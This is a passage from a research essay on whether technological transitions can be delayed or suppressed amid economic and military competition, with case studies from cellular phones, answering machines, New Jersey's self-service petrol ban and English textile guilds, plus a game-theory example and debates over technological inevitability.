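# Can a technological transition be delayed or suppressed under global economic competition?

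## What it means to delay or suppress a technological transition

A technological transition is the replacement of one widespread way of doing something by another, together with the changes in work and institutions that follow. For example, most American petrol stations once employed attendants to fill customers' tanks (Knee Regulatory Research Center, *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants*, 2026). In the 1970s stations began to let drivers fill their own tanks, and attendants are now rare outside New Jersey. People have long disagreed about whether anyone can delay or prevent such a change while firms and countries compete. The competition argument is that restraint fails because those who adopt a more efficient technology outcompete those who do not. Others point to technologies that people did hold back, and think that delay is sometimes worthwhile.

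"Stopping a technology" can describe both a regulator who takes ten years to make a decision and a firm that keeps an invention off the market, but these cases bear on the competition argument in different ways.

### Delay, suppression and steering

Delay means that a technology arrives or spreads later than it otherwise would have. Mobile phones in the United States are a well-documented example. In December 1971 AT&T, which held a monopoly on the American telephone system, sent the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the regulator of the airwaves, a technical description of a cellular network. The first commercial system opened in Chicago in October 1983. Davis, in *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*, describes the FCC orders, court case and congressional inquiry of the intervening years, most of which concerned who should get the frequencies: AT&T and the other telephone companies,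 their smaller rivals, or both. The economist Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, estimates the delay at seven to ten years and attributes it to the FCC's indecision. The FCC had no policy against mobile phones, but it delayed them because it could not settle who should sell them.

Suppression keeps a feasible and useful technology out of use, in one place or everywhere, with no planned end. New Jersey has forbidden drivers to pump their own petrol since 1949. According to the Knee Regulatory Research Center, the ban began when a small station offered self-service at lower prices and its larger competitors petitioned for a law against it, citing safety and jobs. Pumps were riskier then, so the safety argument may have had some merit. Pumps later improved and the rest of the country switched to self-service, but New Jersey kept its law.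 Oregon passed a similar ban in 1951 and repealed it in rural areas in 2017 and everywhere in 2023. In hindsight Oregon's ban looks like a 72-year delay, but nobody had planned it as one, and delay differs from suppression in what people intend rather than in how long it lasts. A halt that its makers intend to lift, on some date or under some condition, is a moratorium, though one that they renew often enough becomes hard to tell from suppression.

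Steering changes which technology comes first. In 1958 the FCC had to choose between mobile radio and broadcast television for a wide band of frequencies, and it chose television, which gained channels 14 to 83. The FCC later proposed taking back part of that band for cellular phones, which the broadcasters opposed. Americans therefore got room for more television stations first and mobile phones later, without any ban. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes one deliberate form of steering, "differential technological development", in which governments hold back risky technologies while investing in research that lowers the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse.

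A common reply to examples of delay is that the technology came in the end. Mobile phones certainly did. But a claim about delay is a claim about dates, and a launch in 1983 is no evidence against a launch that could have happened in 1975. The missing years have consequences of their own, which economists can at least try to measure. Before a product goes on sale, consumers cannot buy it at any price, so Hausman treats its price in those years as one so high that nobody would buy. He calls this the virtual price. The yearly gain to consumers from the launch is then roughly

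gain = ½ × (virtual price − market price) × quantity sold.

He used prices and subscriptions in the thirty largest American markets between 1989 and 1993 to estimate a gain of about $50 billion a year, and he put the total cost of the delay to consumers at close to $100 billion. These estimates are imprecise. The yearly figure has a standard error of about $22 billion, and the total leaves out any benefits of the FCC's deliberations, such as two competing networks in each city instead of the one in earlier plans. Even a quarter of that total would be a large loss, although the phones did eventually arrive.

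A delayed product may also differ from the one people could have had earlier. In 1970 the FCC proposed 64 megahertz of frequencies for a single cellular system, but by 1982 it had cut this to 20 megahertz for each network. According to Davis, AT&T estimated that the change raised the cost per user from about $650 to about $1,600, excluding the car telephone.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a mathematical model of how to regulate a dangerous technology that nobody can undo, treats restraint today as a way to preserve the option of halting the technology if people learn in the meantime that it is too dangerous. On that view, a delay can be worthwhile even if the technology eventually arrives, because nobody knew beforehand that it would prove safe.

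### What is held back, where, and by whom

A technology can work long before it is adopted, as the answering machine did. For six months in 1934, callers to Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, heard a recorded greeting and could leave a message, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold*. AT&T's local companies began leasing such machines to customers only in 1950, according to Morton's *Answering Machines*. In the meantime, AT&T restrained development by ordering its laboratory to stop research on magnetic recording, the principle behind the machine. It also restrained adoption by forbidding customers to connect machines made by other firms, a rule that the FCC backed.

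AT&T's ban on connecting machines to its network worked better than its order to stop work on magnetic tape, because AT&T owned the lines. The law professor Wu points out in *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years* that German engineers went on developing tape, which eventually reached America as an import. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay on how countries regulate new technology, gives the opposite rule of thumb, that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread, since an existing design is easy to copy. That may well hold for governments regulating an innovative country, but it did not hold for AT&T, which had a monopoly on the network but could not stop others from inventing.

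Restraint on adoption also tends to slow development. AI Impacts, a research group that studies such cases, explains why in its essay *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* The cost of making a product usually falls fairly regularly as the total number made rises, as it has for wind and solar power. When sales are lower, producers get less practice, so the product stays expensive and unproven, which further reduces demand.

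Whether a technology has been suppressed depends as much on place as on stage. Most rich countries had prohibited leaded petrol by the 1980s, yet drivers in 117 countries were still using it in 2002, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's press release *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). The last country to give it up, Algeria, did so in July 2021. A ban in some places therefore does not show that a technology has been suppressed in general. New Jersey, for example, has suppressed self-service petrol within the state, but drivers in the other 49 states fill their own tanks.

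A ban or a promise can also exist mostly on paper. In the mid-1970s, when the police and government were worried about speeding street gangs, Japan's carmakers' association suggested that its members mark no speedometer above 180 kilometres an hour. The Japan Times' *Why Japan finally got its foot off the brake* (2008) describes this as part of a wider habit of "mutual self-restraint", which also covered engine power. The power limit lasted until 2004, when Honda announced a car that exceeded it. But the motoring site Car Throttle's *The Japanese Gentleman's Agreement Explained* calls the agreement "comical at best" and strongly hints that some engines had already exceeded the limit while their published power figures stayed within it.

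The carmakers also illustrate coordinated restraint, in which rivals hold back together. AT&T, by contrast, shelved magnetic tape on its own. A firm that holds back alone risks losing business to a competitor, whereas rivals who hold back together keep their relative positions as long as each expects the rest to comply. Car Throttle writes that each Japanese maker knew the others would soon follow once one of them broke the deal on paper, and they did. Coordination also restrains only those who join. European and American makers had made no such promise, and by the early 2000s they were advertising much more powerful cars.

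### Leakage and substitutes

Leakage occurs when a restricted activity moves to places that do not restrict it. Leakage can defeat a rule even when everyone the rule covers obeys it, because the harm continues elsewhere. The place that imposed the restriction also loses the business.

Not every restricted activity leaks to places without the restriction. New Jersey drivers could cross into Pennsylvania to pump their own petrol, but petrol is cheaper in New Jersey, and News 12 New Jersey's *New Oregon law leaves New Jersey as final state* reports that many drivers from neighbouring states fill up there. The Knee Regulatory Research Center cites an estimate that the ban on self-service adds about 4.4 cents to the price of a gallon, which would hardly justify a detour. Used cars cross borders more readily, and UNEP counts millions of poor-quality vehicles exported from Europe, the United States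 and Japan to poorer countries. When a car is exported because it no longer meets the rules at home, its pollution has leaked. UNEP does not say how many are exported for that reason, and many old cars would be sold to poorer buyers anyway.

The German tape recorders came from engineers who were already pursuing magnetic recording independently, so AT&T's order did not move any work abroad. It left magnetic recording to people already working on it. For AT&T the result was much the same as leakage, but the distinction matters when judging whether a restraint caused the activity elsewhere.

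A substitute is another technology that does nearly the same job at nearly the same cost. In 1936 AT&T began offering a service that forwarded a customer's calls to a distant switchboard, where an operator wrote down the messages. Recording History's *AT&T’s Response* describes the service as reliable but expensive, so it was a substitute for the answering machine only for customers who could afford it. Substitutes make restraint cheaper and therefore less impressive. A country that gives up one fuel additive when it can easily buy another has not resisted much. Some substitutes need investment before they can be used. The campaign against leaded petrol, for example, had to fund refinery upgrades.

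### What counts as a case of restraint

Many inventions fail because they work poorly. A case counts as restraint only if the technology was feasible, someone stood to gain from it, and people held it back for a reason other than poor performance.

Early electric cars are a disputed example of a delayed transition. They held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s and then lost it. Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), lists their decline among delays caused by cultural preference, arguing that buyers saw petrol engines as more masculine and better suited to touring. In a comment on Maas's work, Gietelink Oldenziel doubted that such a weak effect could explain the decline, and noted that the energy density of batteries rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. If batteries were that poor in 1910, petrol cars may simply have been better, and nobody held electric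 cars back. The objection seems right as far as it goes, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the technology was restrained.

Maas warns that people who look back at an abandoned technology tend to assume it would never have worked. AT&T had a working answering machine in 1934, but it hid the research so thoroughly that the machine stayed unknown until the historian Mark Clark found the inventor's notebook in the 1990s. An executive had explained the company's objection in 1930, writing that a recording device on the line "would greatly restrict the use of the telephone" because callers would fear that someone was taping them.

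The AT&T case passes the test, but AT&T probably does not account for the whole delay in the adoption of answering machines. According to a version of Wu's account in Communications of the ACM, the machines did not sell widely until the 1980s in the United States or in most of the world. AT&T had no power to forbid them in most of the world. Morton attributes the demand of the mid-1970s to falling costs.

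The hardest part to establish is often whether someone stood to gain. This is easy for mobile phones, because New Yorkers could wait years for a place on the older car-telephone service, and FCC commissioner Fogarty wrote in April 1981 that demand had "far exceeded available supply" (*Statement of Commissioner Joseph R. Fogarty*, 1981). It is less clear for vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Such trials might have brought the covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but AI Impacts doubts that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more from the extra weeks. A large benefit to society gives no particular firm or official an incentive to act unless they can collect a share of it.

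AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects case studies, sets a stricter test: an actor must have expected substantial value from a technology and passed it up to avoid harm to others. AT&T fails that test because it feared for its own revenue. New Jersey's larger petrol stations fail it too, though both cases pass the looser test. An actor's motive matters less than the competitive pressure it faced when the question is whether restraint can survive competition. AT&T is weak evidence on that question because no rival could offer its customers another telephone line.

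That is why this report compares cases in which competitive pressure varied. If competition had been mild in all of them, we could learn little about the competition argument from successful restraint, and if everyone had used the same method of restraint, failure might be due to the method. The seven cases differ in both pressure and method: textile machinery in Britain and Europe from 1550 to 1840, cargo automation at American ports, nuclear power, genetically modified crops in Europe, ozone-depleting chemicals under the Montreal Protocol, human cloning and heritable gene editing, and the attempts since 2023 to slow frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Because they are not a random sample, they cannot show how often restraint succeeds. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, but he says many of them still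 need investigation.

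## The argument that competition makes new technology unstoppable

A petrol station that lets drivers fill their own tanks saves an attendant's wages and can charge less. Drivers who care about price go there, and the other stations have to copy it or lose business. This can happen even if every owner in town dislikes self-service. New Jersey's stations avoided it only because the state legislature could ban self-service at all of them.

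No legislature binds every country, and people who think technology is unstoppable apply the same reasoning to states. A country that forbids a cheaper way of making things sells less abroad, and a country that forbids a better weapon is easier to threaten. Its government eventually lifts the ban, or keeps it and matters less and less to everyone else. Laid out in steps, the competition argument has four premises:

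1. The technology gives whoever adopts it lower costs or more power.
2. Part of that advantage comes at the expense of those who abstain, who lose customers, income or security.
3. Nobody has authority over all the rivals, so at least one of them will adopt.
4. Those who abstain either give up their restraint or lose the resources that made their restraint matter.

If these premises all hold for a technology, it will spread whatever most people think of it. The logic is hard to fault, so people mostly dispute how often the premises hold and how long the process takes. New Jersey's ban on self-service gasoline has probably lasted so long because it did not lead other states to take New Jersey's income or threaten its security.

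The political scientist Allan Dafoe named this mechanism "military-economic adaptationism" in 2015. He claims that economic and military competition confine societies and their technologies to fairly predictable paths. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he presented this claim as an answer to an old saying among historians that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe agreed, but added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". He argued that once one group uses a technology to gain an advantage, other groups come under pressure to adopt it, and those that refuse lose their resources to the group that adopted it. The technology can therefore become dominant even if nobody changes their mind, because a community that rejects it on principle for ever may still end up as a tiny part of the world.

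Dafoe also limits the claim by scale. Many scholars of technology are constructivists, who hold that people's interests and choices shape which technologies a society gets, and he thinks that they and the determinists can both be right at different scales. In 1958, for example, FCC officials were choosing between television and mobile radio, and it is easy to imagine them choosing differently. Across the whole world, though, telephones spread nearly everywhere between 1900 and 2000. Competition needs many rivals and a long time to weed out those who abstain, so the argument is weakest for one country over one decade, which is the scale at which most governments consider a delay.

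### An example with two countries

Suppose two countries each earn 50 a year. If only one adopts a new technology, it takes 30 from the other, perhaps by winning its export customers. This 30 is the competitive gain, g. Every adoption also does damage worth 20 to each country, for instance through pollution. This 20 is the harm, H. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B abstains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
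| **A abstains** | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 0, B earns 60 |
| **A adopts** | A earns 60, B earns 0 | A earns 10, B earns 10 |

If only one country adopts, it earns 50 + 30 − 20 = 60 and its rival earns 50 − 30 − 20 = 0. If both adopt, the competitive gains cancel out, but each country suffers the harm twice and earns 50 − 20 − 20 = 10.

Country A does better by adopting the technology, whether or not country B adopts it. If B abstains, A earns 60 by adopting and 50 by abstaining. If B adopts, A earns 10 by adopting and 0 by abstaining. B is in the same position, so both adopt and earn 10 each, although they would have earned 50 each if both had abstained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

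The general rule follows from writing out what a country earns:

earnings = 50 + g(a − b) − H(a + b)

Here a is 1 if the country adopts and 0 if it abstains, and b is the same for its rival. Adopting adds g − H to the country's earnings, whatever its rival does. A country that cares only about its own earnings therefore adopts when g exceeds H. If other countries impose a penalty T on adopters, it adopts when g exceeds H + T. In this example, any penalty above 10 would be enough to deter adoption. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals relied partly on trade restrictions as a penalty of this kind.

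The problem arises because each country counts only its own share of the harm. The 30 that a lone adopter gains is money the other country loses, so each adoption leaves the two countries 40 worse off in total. When H is larger than g, neither country wants the technology, so restraint is easy. When H is positive but smaller than g, both countries would be better off if neither adopted, yet each is tempted to adopt. A promise to abstain does not remove the temptation, because a country that breaks it still gains a net 10.

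The example leaves out time, which can make restraint easier. If the two countries face the same choice every year and each can see what the other does, the first to adopt might earn 60 for one year and then 10 a year once its rival follows. It would do better over time by holding back and earning 50 every year. Two rivals who expect quick retaliation can therefore hold back together without any formal penalty, much as Japan's carmakers did for a time with engine power. This fails if adoption is easy to hide, or if the first adopter gains so much in the first year that its rival can never retaliate. People who call restraint hopeless usually have in mind a technology that gives the first adopter this kind of lead.

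### Two centuries of technology adoption

If competition between states pushes them to adopt new technology, they should adopt it faster when competition is stronger. Milner and Solstad tested this on records from 1820 to 2008 in *Technological Change and the International System* (2021).

Milner and Solstad observe that governments often hold technology back. Most countries import most of their technology, so their governments mainly decide whether to let it in, and established industries lobby against it. Milner and Solstad cite an estimate that lobbying accounts for half of the observed variation in how technologies spread. In their mathematical model, a government chooses how much to support a new technology. Firms that would lose from it offer the government political support for blocking it, and consumers offer support for allowing it. The country may then have a dispute with another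 country, which it is more likely to win if it is technologically advanced. As disputes become more likely, the government gains more from adoption, and the firms resist less because they too would suffer if their country lost.

The data cover twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in about 160 countries. They give the yearly growth in units per person, such as kilometres of railway, for each technology in each country. They exclude a technology once it was outdated, so that a country sending fewer telegrams after the telephone arrived would not appear technologically backward.

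They measured competition indirectly, by how unevenly power was spread among states. A state's share of power is its average share of the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. The index of concentration is then

concentration = √[(Σsᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

where sᵢ is the share of state i and n is the number of states. It would be 0 if all states were equally powerful and 1 if a single state had everything. Over the period it varied between 0.22 and 0.42. Milner and Solstad take low concentration as a sign of strong competition, and they support this by showing that wars, military disputes and high military spending were more common when concentration was low.

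Countries did adopt technology faster in those periods. A fall in concentration of one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, went with a rise in the annual growth of technology use from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent. Over ten years, use per person would grow by about half at the lower rate and by roughly three-quarters at the higher one. The estimated effect was larger than that of a similar change in a country's political regime or exposure to war. It was about 20 per cent larger when the researchers left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign rival. One would expect this if governments were adopting technology partly for security.

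Sweden's railways illustrate how this can happen. By 1853 Swedish politicians had debated and rejected state funding for railways for more than a quarter of a century, and private schemes had failed too. Some opponents warned that railways might spread cholera, and large landowners feared the political effects of industrialisation. Then the Crimean War broke out, and the government soon committed to large public investments. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s the state was spending almost 15 per cent of its revenue on building them. Swedes had long known that trains could carry troops, but in 1853 they began to feel more threatened. This is a single case, which the researchers chose to illustrate their theory, but the order of events fits. It also shows how long domestic opponents could delay a technology that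 cut freight rates by more than half, as long as the country felt safe.

The statistical evidence is weaker on cause and effect. Milner and Solstad ran Granger tests, which check whether adding one series' past values improves a prediction of another series made from its own past. Past changes in concentration helped predict adoption, but not the reverse. They acknowledge that this establishes an order in time but not a cause, and that concentration and adoption probably influence each other in the long run. Steel production and energy use, which are part of the index, also partly measure technology, so the index could be linked to adoption by construction, although the result held when the researchers removed both. Concentration also changes slowly, so two centuries contain only a handful of separate episodes.

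The choice of technologies matters more for the competition argument, because all twenty came to be widely used in many countries. A technology that governments had suppressed everywhere could not have been among them. The study is therefore good evidence that competition speeds up technologies that succeed, but almost no evidence on whether competition defeats suppression. It also suggests that competitive pressure rises and falls, which leaves governments more room for restraint in some decades than in others.

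### Claims that the destination is fixed

Some people go further and hold that the final outcome is settled, whatever the pace. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological work more or less stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He relies mainly on two reasons other than competition. As instruments and general knowledge improve, a neglected technology becomes easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough. People may also reach the same capability by another route. Suppressing a technology permanently would therefore mean preventing everyone from developing it, even as doing so became easier.

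Bostrom does not claim that the conjecture is certain. Some capabilities might stay out of reach however long people tried, and people might never develop some that they could. The conjecture is about developing capabilities, and Bostrom points out that people may not use a capability they have obtained. Everyone might know how to clone a human being, for example, without anyone doing it. The conjecture also allows for delay, since Bostrom accepts that research funding decisions can bring some capabilities sooner than others.

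The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, make a much stronger claim. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order no matter what anyone chooses now. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can slow but cannot keep from reaching the valley floor.

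As evidence, Barnett and colleagues point out that inventors often have the same idea at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that developed apart. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, money, tax officials and professional armies. They argue that this happens because a problem often has only one efficient solution.

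Simultaneous invention is a good reason to doubt that one inventor or firm can hold a technology back. AT&T couldn't hold back magnetic tape because German engineers kept working on it. But nobody was trying to stop both Hall and Héroult, so their case is weak evidence of what happens when most governments oppose a technology together. The Aztec comparison concerns very general features, such as irrigation and bureaucracy. Societies that share these features can still differ in nearly everything a government might want to decide.

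Barnett and colleagues discuss two counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They argue that countries could restrain nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams were substitutes, and that human cloning would take many decades, if not centuries, to give anyone much of an advantage. Cloning became feasible only about one generation ago, so its absence is weak evidence that a technology can be suppressed. They ultimately defend the narrower claim that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Their main example is nuclear weapons, which several countries built despite international efforts to limit them. They also cite the American government's attempt in the 1990s to restrict strong encryption, which collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

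The narrower claim is far more plausible, and it matches the two-country example, where a large enough g outweighs any likely H and T. Nuclear weapons are a mixed case, though. Most countries still have none, and Milner and Solstad cite research showing that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology despite their fierce rivalry. Even this strong version of the argument does not rule out delay. Barnett and colleagues concede that delaying or regulating even a decisive technology may be possible, and deny only that humanity can forgo it entirely.

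### Where the argument is weak

Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply from the same month, objects that no outcome could refute the Mechanize position. A technology that has arrived counts as inevitable, while one that has not is either still too early or was not decisive after all. The objection seems right about the broad claim. Barnett and colleagues chose "quick, overwhelming" advantages as their criterion when they already knew how nuclear power and cloning had turned out, and they give no figure for either word. A fair test would require stating in advance how large an advantage is and how soon it comes.

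The claim that a technology will eventually arrive is hard to refute, but it may still be true. Bostrom gives the example of a traveller who will certainly have reached her destination after five hours, although her location after one hour is hard to predict. Long-run predictions can likewise be safer than short-run ones, but they are less useful. A government considering a ten-year moratorium needs to know what would happen in those ten years, and a prediction that the technology will arrive eventually would be equally true if it arrived in two years or two hundred.

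Drago also disputes the history. The peoples of Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, even though the Maya built raised roads, one more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals, but Drago answers that people can push carts and wheelbarrows. The essay *No True Scotland* collects other surprising differences between premodern societies to argue that more paths were open than people tend to assume. It allows that such cases may count for less in the modern world.

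The unused wheel refutes the idea that people always adopt an efficient technology once they know of it, but it is weaker evidence against the competition argument. No neighbour with carts was taking trade or land from the Maya, so they could do without carts at little risk. If anything, the case suggests that restraint lasts where competitive pressure is weak, which Dafoe would also expect. Today a country can rarely assume that its rivals don't know about a useful technology.

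A more serious weakness is that competition can push firms to adopt a technology without pushing them to adopt every version of it. A carmaker could hardly have survived in 1990 without making petrol engines, but Japan's carmakers could all cap their speedometers. The rule from the two-country example applies to each feature separately. The pressure to leave out a safeguard depends on how much a rival would gain by doing so, which may be very little even when the gain from the technology as a whole is enormous.

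Drago and Barnett and colleagues disagree about whether AI that assists workers can stay competitive with AI that replaces them. Barnett and colleagues, who founded Mechanize, use the example of cleaning a room. A vacuum cleaner still needs a person to operate it, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They conclude that AI which replaces workers will outcompete AI which assists them in the long run. Drago, who co-founded the start-up Workshop Labs, thinks assistive AI could stay competitive for a long time, because people who want to keep their jobs would pay for it. He compares it to renewable energy, which was once much more expensive than fossil fuels. Governments and investors paid for it anyway, and it became cheap enough to compete.

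The renewable energy example is strong because it shows that the most efficient technology depends partly on what people chose to pay for earlier. But the subsidies worked because the cost of renewable energy had a long way to fall. If a machine eventually does a whole job better and more cheaply than a person working with a machine, the person would need subsidies for ever, and the competition argument would apply to whoever paid for the subsidies. Drago accepts that steering technology this way is hard, and thinks it has to start early, while ordinary workers still have money to spend on tools that keep them useful.

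Drago is less persuasive when he says that Mechanize's founders would not need to recruit, as they do at the end of their essay, if they really believed full automation was inevitable. They claim that it is certain to come, but they also think that people can hasten it, and hiring engineers is a sensible way to do that. Their commercial interest is still a reason to read the essay with some care, and the same goes for Drago's reply.

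### Belief in inevitability

Well-informed people disagree about this even when they agree about the technology. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) examines claims that AI is bound to transform society and argues that the disagreement is mainly philosophical. Anyone who takes a position has to make assumptions about whether something non-biological can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technology as a whole will keep accelerating, grow steadily or level off. According to the paper, scientific proof cannot settle any of these questions.

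Their history of forecasting gives some support to this view. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth in coal extraction to a general law of accelerating progress, and he later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil still argues for long-run exponential growth. His critic Theodore Modis argues that growth under competition follows an S-shaped curve and eventually levels off. In 2005 Modis fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72 per cent, but in the United States it is now around 92 per cent. Kurzweil and Modis could each fit their preferred curve to past data, but neither could tell from the fit where the curve would bend.

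Fisher and Severini probably go too far if their point extends to predictions with dates, because people can check within a few years whether a machine does a certain job and whether the firms that bought it are taking customers from those that did not. The point holds much better for claims about what must happen eventually.

Belief in a coming transformation also adds to the competition, because it gives believers a reason to get there first. The computer scientist Vinge made this part of his case in 1993, when he argued that people would stop at nothing to be the first to create superintelligent machines. In the two-country example, each government acts on the competitive gain g that it expects, which may be wrong. Suppose both expect 30 when the true figure is 10. A government that knew this would abstain, since adopting alone would bring it 50 + 10 − 20 = 40 instead of 50. But both governments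 adopt and end up with 10 each. They may never discover the mistake, because once both have adopted, the competitive gains cancel out and each country earns 10 whatever g really was.

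## Textile machinery in Britain and Europe, 1550 to 1840

Making woollen cloth by hand took several kinds of skilled worker. Scribblers and combers prepared the wool, spinners turned it into yarn, weavers made the cloth, and shearmen raised and trimmed its surface. Between 1550 and 1840 inventors mechanised most of these jobs, and the workers often tried to keep the machines out. They sometimes succeeded for a decade or two, but only in particular towns or counties.

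Many of these workers belonged to craft guilds, associations of people in one trade in one town. Guilds did not begin as opponents of machinery. *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions* (Desmet, Greif and Parente, 2018) cites a database of English guilds founded mainly before 1492. Only 110 of the 639 guilds with known rules regulated their members' work, while the rest organised things like religious ceremonies and mutual aid. By the seventeenth century, guilds mostly protected their members' incomes. They usually accepted inventions that saved capital or made their members' skills more valuable, but fought machines that saved labour.

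The law often helped tradesmen who opposed new machines. In 1551 the English Parliament banned gig mills, which mechanised part of the shearmen's work, and English judges tended to protect established trades. Several continental cities banned the ribbon loom, which wove many ribbons at once. Competition between towns could prevent such bans. Leiden's guilds asked for one, but in 1604 the city government refused because it feared that the industry would move to nearby Delft, where guilds were weaker.

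England's shearmen later faced the same difficulty. In the West of England, which made much of the country's woollen cloth, they prevented the widespread use of gig mills for nearly two decades through lawsuits, strikes and violence. Gloucestershire's shearmen already used the machine on fine cloth and were less inclined to violence, so mill owners there were the first to use it on rough cloth, in 1794. According to Desmet and colleagues, drawing on the historian Adrian Randall, the shearmen of Wiltshire and Somerset gave up because they were losing business to Gloucestershire's cheaper mills. Parliament repealed the old statute in 1809.

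### When a guild gives way

Desmet and colleagues built a mathematical model to explain why guilds resisted for so long and then stopped. In the model, workshops in two identical towns start with a craft method that needs skilled workers. A machine then becomes available that produces more per worker. Lower-paid, unskilled labourers can operate it, but it is expensive to install.

In a small town no workshop sells enough to recover the cost of installation, so the guild has nothing to block. As the town grows, its workshops grow too, and at some point a machine would pay. The skilled workers now stand to lose their higher wage. In the model they can veto the machine, and they do so unless someone makes up their loss. A displaced craftsman can still work as a labourer, so the guild gives way when

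profit from the machines per guild member + unskilled wage ≥ skilled wage.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 weavers earn 12 each and labourers earn 9. Customers spend 1,200 on cloth, and all of it goes to the weavers. If the town trades with nobody, its people still spend 1,200 on cloth after the machines arrive, because the model assumes they spend a fixed share of their income on it. Cloth is so much cheaper that the workshops sell far more and need more workers than before, say 110. Wages come to 990, which leaves a profit of 210, or 2.10 for each of the original weavers. Each weaver's wage has fallen by 3, so the guild keeps its veto. The result does not depend on these numbers, because if revenue stays the same and more people share it, the original weavers cannot all be as well off as they were.

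Suppose the town can sell to its neighbour. Its cheaper cloth wins customers there, and revenue rises to 1,500. If the workshops employ 125 people, wages total 1,125 and the profit is 375, or 3.75 for each weaver. That more than covers the loss, so the guild accepts the machines. The extra revenue comes at the neighbour's expense, like the competitive gain g in the two-country example.

Growth in the town's own population therefore makes employers want the machine but never persuades the guild to accept it. The guild accepts the machine only if the town has rivals close enough to take customers from.

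The history fits the model only loosely. In the model, employers use the profits from new customers to buy the guild's consent, whereas the shearmen of Wiltshire gave up because they were losing customers. Few displaced workers received anything close to full compensation. Desmet and colleagues treat poor relief, private guards, lobbying and troops as other ways in which profits overcame resistance. That may be a reasonable way to predict when resistance fails, but dispersing workers with soldiers does not compensate them.

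### Evidence from English and Italian towns

English towns came much closer together. For the average city, Desmet and colleagues calculated the radius within which the population of other cities equalled its own. This radius fell from 93 kilometres in 1400 to 44 in 1700 and 21 in 1800. They also compared patents across 38 counties around 1700, 1750 and 1800. Counties whose cities had more people living in other cities nearby produced more patents, even after allowing for the size of each county's urban population. A wider measure of market size, which included each city's own inhabitants, had no such positive effect. This is what the theory predicts, although patents record where a machine was invented and the theory is about where it was adopted.

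The researchers then set the model so that guilds would begin blocking machines in 1600. Using data on later English cities, the model predicted that the blocking would end in 1822, when the average city had about 31,600 inhabitants. If cities had stayed as far apart as in 1400, guilds would have kept blocking machines until the average city had about 65,100. I would not put much weight on the exact year, since some inputs are rough. The transport costs come from four goods, and the share of craftsmen's time spent on work other than production is a guess.

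China is a useful comparison because its markets were large. In 1776 it had about 20 million city dwellers to England's 1.5 million, but its cities were further apart. The average Chinese city had to reach out 54 kilometres to find a population equal to its own, compared with 37 in England. Trade-based guilds multiplied in China in the late nineteenth century, just as European labour-saving machines were becoming available. China and England differed in many other ways, but the comparison counts against the idea that a large market is enough to overcome resistance.

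Desmet and Parente (2013), in *Resistance to Technology Adoption*, used data on 1,385 guilds in 55 Italian cities from the fourteenth century to the nineteenth. Until the mid-eighteenth century, cities without guilds had about 10,000 inhabitants on average, and cities with guilds had slightly more than 35,000. Cities then lost their guilds, at an average size of about 45,000 inhabitants, and by 1825 the cities without guilds were larger than those with them. The probability that a city had a guild thus rose with its size and then fell.

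This evidence has two problems. First, governments abolished 90 per cent of the guilds whose reason for closing is known. The Kingdom of Naples, for example, abolished guilds in all its cities at once in 1821, regardless of city size. Desmet and Parente answer that governments could abolish guilds only once they were already weak, which is plausible but hard to check. Second, when they compared cities only with others in the same state, the fall in guilds at large city sizes was no longer statistically significant in the yearly data, though it was in half-century averages.

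City size is also the wrong measure for the 2018 model. In the 2013 model, a large enough market overcomes guild resistance by itself, but in the 2018 model it never does so without trade between towns. The Italian data therefore mainly support the 2013 model. The data also record whether a city had guilds, not whether the guilds were blocking anything.

### Leicester's ban on spinning machines

Workers could also block machines without a guild. In March 1773 two hosiers in Leicester, a centre of stocking-making, acquired an improved knitting frame. According to one report it was a third faster than existing frames, but a rumour spread that one man using it could do the work of sixty. Wykes (1978), in *The Leicester Riots of 1773 and 1787*, describes how a crowd of perhaps a thousand gathered in the market place. One of the hosiers offered to demonstrate the frame and promised to hand it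 over for destruction if it proved harmful. The crowd seized it before the demonstration began, paraded it round the town and pulled it apart. The hosiers then promised to make no new frames that might reduce employment.

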